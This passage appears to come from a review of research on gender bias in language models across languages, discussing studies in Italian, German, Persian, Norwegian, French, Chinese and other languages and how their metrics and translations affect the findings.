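In a language like Italian, researchers can state the gender in the job title and check whether the model keeps to it. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) did this with 813 Italian occupations, and with 436 English ones for comparison. Each Italian title had a masculine, a feminine and a neutral form, such as "avvocato", "avvocata" and "avvocat*" for a lawyer, while the English prompts used "he", "she" and "they". Nine open models completed openings such as "la farmacista è considerata" ("the [female] pharmacist is considered"), and two annotators read 4,500 of the completions.

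The models gave the person the wrong gender in 0.33% of the English texts and 36.6% of the Italian ones. They never got a man's gender wrong. In most of the errors, they described a woman or a person of unstated gender as a man.

The 36.6% combines feminine and neutral prompts, and models have seen few neutral words like "avvocat*". But the sample had equal numbers of texts for each gender, so neutral prompts can account for at most 33.3% of the texts. At least 3.3% must come from feminine prompts, which means that at least one in ten of those went wrong. In English, the same reasoning shows that at most one in a hundred did.

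Some of the gap exists because there are more chances to make a mistake in Italian. If a woman is "considered an expert", the English phrase can't be wrong, but the Italian must be "un'esperta", not "un esperto". But those chances are about the same for men and women, so the fact that the models made no errors about men is the best evidence here that they default to men.

#### Can a stereotype override German grammar?

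In *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), the noun again marks the gender, but the model only has to supply a pronoun. In one passage, the vet ("die Tierärztin") needed coffee because she had got up early. The next sentence, about the vet not working at weekends, has a gap where "she" belongs. The article, the noun and the earlier pronoun all show that the vet is a woman. In harder versions, up to five sentences about somebody else come between these two sentences.

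Researchers translated 60 occupations from an English test into German and compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "er" (he), "sie" (she) and two newer gender-neutral pronouns. With no earlier sentence, the models matched "er" and "sie" to the noun almost perfectly. When an introduction came first, with zero to five sentences between it and the test sentence, they were right 66.5% of the time for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". The difference was not significant.

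Some occupations did lead the models to choose grammatically wrong pronouns. In the accusative case, the models too often chose "ihn" (him) for hairdressers, planners and chefs, and "sie" (her) for counsellors, cashiers and brokers. This doesn't look much like stereotyping, since most hairdressers are women and most brokers are men. The ranking of occupations also changed from one grammatical case to another, with no significant correlation in any model, whereas a stereotype about hairdressers shouldn't depend on whether the hairdresser is the subject or the object of the sentence.

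Mewes and colleagues conclude that stereotyping is weak in this test, and that German shows less bias than English because it marks gender more often. I think the result shows only that an occupation rarely overrides a stated gender. The test doesn't measure which gender a model would use if the prompt didn't state one. The readers in the Spanish experiments of the 1990s likewise still had the stereotype, even though it no longer affected how they read the pronoun.

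### When neither noun nor pronoun states it

Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, needed another marker of gender for Persian, so they used names. They described a person to four models and asked for a suitable Persian name. Some prompts mentioned one of ten professions, and others mentioned a field of study, a colour or a sport. They ran each of the 96 prompts 100 times, and repeated them in English with English names.

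Two online tools then classified the names as female or male. The tools disagreed on 13.2% of the Persian names but only 3.5% of the English ones, so the Persian results contain more measurement error. (The researchers settled disagreements with Iran's official register of names.)

In both languages, nurses and psychologists mostly got women's names, while engineers, plumbers and carpenters got almost none. But the comparison between the languages is confusing. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian, yet their skew index is higher in English for three of the four models. The index is the average of

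|2p − 1|

where p is the share of female names for each profession or other item. It is twice the distance from an even split that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses, and it ignores direction in the same way. An invented example shows how both statements could be true:

| | Nurse | Teacher | Engineer | Average female share | Skew index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 40% | 10% | 0% | 17% | 0.67 |
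| English | 100% | 90% | 0% | 63% | 0.93 |

The Persian answers include far fewer women, while the English answers divide the jobs more sharply between women and men. A difference like this probably explains the contradiction, since Kalhor and Bahrak got more female names in English.

### What changes when a list is translated?

A translated job title may have a meaning that the English one lacks. In Italian, "mietitrice" can mean a woman who harvests crops or a harvesting machine, and many other feminine job titles share their endings with names for machines. Casula and colleagues found that models misread the job title as an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole in about 28% of the feminine Italian prompts, compared with 8% of the masculine ones. In English, such misreadings were rare for both genders. A researcher who saw only that the texts about women and men differed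 might mistake this vocabulary problem for a stereotype.

In languages with gendered nouns, one English job title often becomes two words, and the feminine one may be much rarer. A rule such as "keep titles that occur at least 500 times", which Gadhia and colleagues used in English, could keep the Italian "avvocato" (lawyer) and drop "avvocata". The extra forms also make a model's answers harder to compare. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked models to suggest jobs for a friend who had been laid off. Only 4% of the job titles that Llama 3 Instruct produced in English were distinct, compared with 18% in Spanish and 27% in German. The researchers attribute this difference to pairs such as "limpiador" and "limpiadora" (cleaner). If these pairs were counted as different jobs, a model that had only followed the grammar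 would seem to recommend different jobs to men and women. The researchers avoided this by sorting the titles into 22 broad categories.

When a test is translated from English, the sentence around the noun may need rewriting too. German possessives, for instance, change with the thing possessed as well as with its owner. Mewes and colleagues could translate only 111 of their 240 occupation sentences from English and wrote the rest themselves. German and English scores therefore come from partly different tests, even when the list of jobs is the same.

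Even when an occupation noun is translated exactly, the share of women in that occupation can differ between countries. The Persian study found that models produced few female names for engineering, although it cites a UNESCO figure that women are about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran. Kalhor and Bahrak suspect that the models reproduce Western stereotypes. That is plausible, but not all graduates work as engineers, so employment figures would be a fairer comparison.

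#### Norwegian jobs and Norwegian workers

The English method suits Norwegian fairly well, since Norwegian has separate words for "he" and "she" and most of its job titles are gender-neutral. *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) took 418 occupations from Norway's labour statistics instead of translating an American list. The choice of list matters for a job like doctor, which English experiments treat as stereotypically male, because 51.6% of doctors in Norway are women.

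They tested six early models by comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[she/he] is a [job]". The score is 1 if the more likely pronoun matches the majority gender in every occupation. It averages the results for female and male occupations, so a model can't do well by always choosing "he". These are four of the models, with two wordings of the sentence:

| Model | Main training language | "is a" | "works as a" |
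|---|---|---|---|
| NB-BERT Large | Norwegian | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| NorBERT2 | Norwegian | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | About 100 languages | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| mBERT | 104 languages | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The Norwegian models matched Norway's workforce better than the multilingual models did, particularly for jobs dominated by one gender. But changing "is" to "works as" lowered NorBERT2's score by 19 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models in the first column.

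Most of the models treated the 49 evenly mixed jobs as male with the first wording, though some switched to female with the second. The score isn't much use for these jobs because it counts doctors (51.6% women) as female and lawyers (48.1% women) as male. A model that gave both pronouns the same probability in each job would get no credit for being nearly right. The probabilities that Touileb and colleagues plot for individual jobs are better evidence, and for jobs such as judge and associate professor they were mostly far from the real shares. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023), the same team set out to compare models with a normative ideal as well as official statistics.

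### Which findings recur?

The most direct comparison of languages is Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, who gave 12 models the same 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. (Nine of the models took part in French.) The models either chose a gendered word to complete a sentence about the job, or wrote a story or a news report. This produced 89,253 outputs, and each combination of model, language and task received two scores:

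- Stereotype is the share of characters with the expected gender for their job, minus the share with the opposite gender.
- Balance is the share of women minus the share of men.

Both run from −1 to 1. Characters whose gender the program couldn't identify stay in the total but count for neither side.

In English, stereotype scores were 0.5 to 0.8 when the models chose a word, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news reports. The news reports had a balance above 0.6, so the models wrote mostly about women, even in jobs that people associate with men. In Chinese, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 and differed little between tasks. The Chinese results therefore don't support the conclusion, which a researcher might draw from English alone, that longer texts hide the stereotype.

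The surplus of women in English stories does not appear in French ones, where the share of men was more than 40 percentage points higher than the share of women. The masculine generic may explain some of this gap, since "un avocat" can mean any lawyer but may lead the model to write about a man. The gender labels are also less reliable outside English. Human readers agreed with them in 91% of the English cases but in about 82% of the French and Chinese ones. Even so, that much mislabelling seems unlikely to produce a 40-point gap by itself.

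In Czech and Slovenian stories, the balance of masculine and feminine words differs more by model than by language. Derner and Batistič asked models for stories set in 100 everyday places, such as a call centre, and counted the masculine and feminine words for people. In Czech, Gemma 2 27B used 1.02 masculine words for every feminine one, and Mistral 7B used 5.11. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 1.24 in Czech and 1.03 in Slovenian, although it wrote about women more often than men when Mickel and colleagues tested it on English biographies. These ratios count words rather than people. "Stará učitelka přišla" ("the old teacher came") has three feminine words but refers to one woman, so a main character who talks a lot can add more to the count than several minor characters.

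Associations between particular jobs and gender have carried over to other languages much more consistently than the overall lean. Models associate nurses with women and plumbers with men in English, Norwegian and Persian, and the Chinese scores for 18 jobs as a group show the same pattern. But these jobs are strongly stereotyped in all of the countries. The evidence is much weaker for jobs like doctor or engineer, whose gender balance differs between countries. Feng and colleagues also used one set of female and male labels for all three of their languages. If a job is stereotyped differently in China, their score would count a model that follows the Chinese stereotype as going against stereotype.

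The tendency to treat men as the default also recurs across languages. Casula and colleagues looked for the words that best distinguished texts about women from the rest. "Woman" was near the top for every model in both languages, but "man" was not as prominent in texts about men. Neutral forms caused problems in both Italian and German. The German models almost never produced the newer neutral pronouns unless an earlier sentence had used them.

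Post-training had less consistent effects. Compared with the base models, the post-trained models in the Italian study tended to use more words about competence and assertiveness for women in English, but fewer in Italian. Casula and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on English when they try to reduce bias. However, Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama 3 Instruct's job suggestions were less biased than the base model's in English, Spanish and German. They found the least bias in Spanish, which is also evidence against the idea that a language with more gender marking must produce more biased answers.

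A method that works in English can measure something different in another language. Feng and colleagues deleted names and a list of openly gendered words from the stories and news reports, then trained a classifier to identify the main character's gender, much like the résumé experiment in an earlier section. They measured its success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The deletions lowered the AUC by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and by 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by less than 0.04 in French.

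Grammar is a simpler explanation than stereotypes, although the French stories could contain more of them. "Elle est arrivée fatiguée" ("she arrived tired") still describes a woman after the pronoun is removed, because "arrivée" and "fatiguée" have feminine endings. To measure how much gender the content of a French text conveys, researchers would have to neutralise every such ending. Alternatively, they could translate the stories into Persian before training the classifier. This would remove nearly all the grammatical clues at once, but the translation would have to avoid adding stereotypes of its own.
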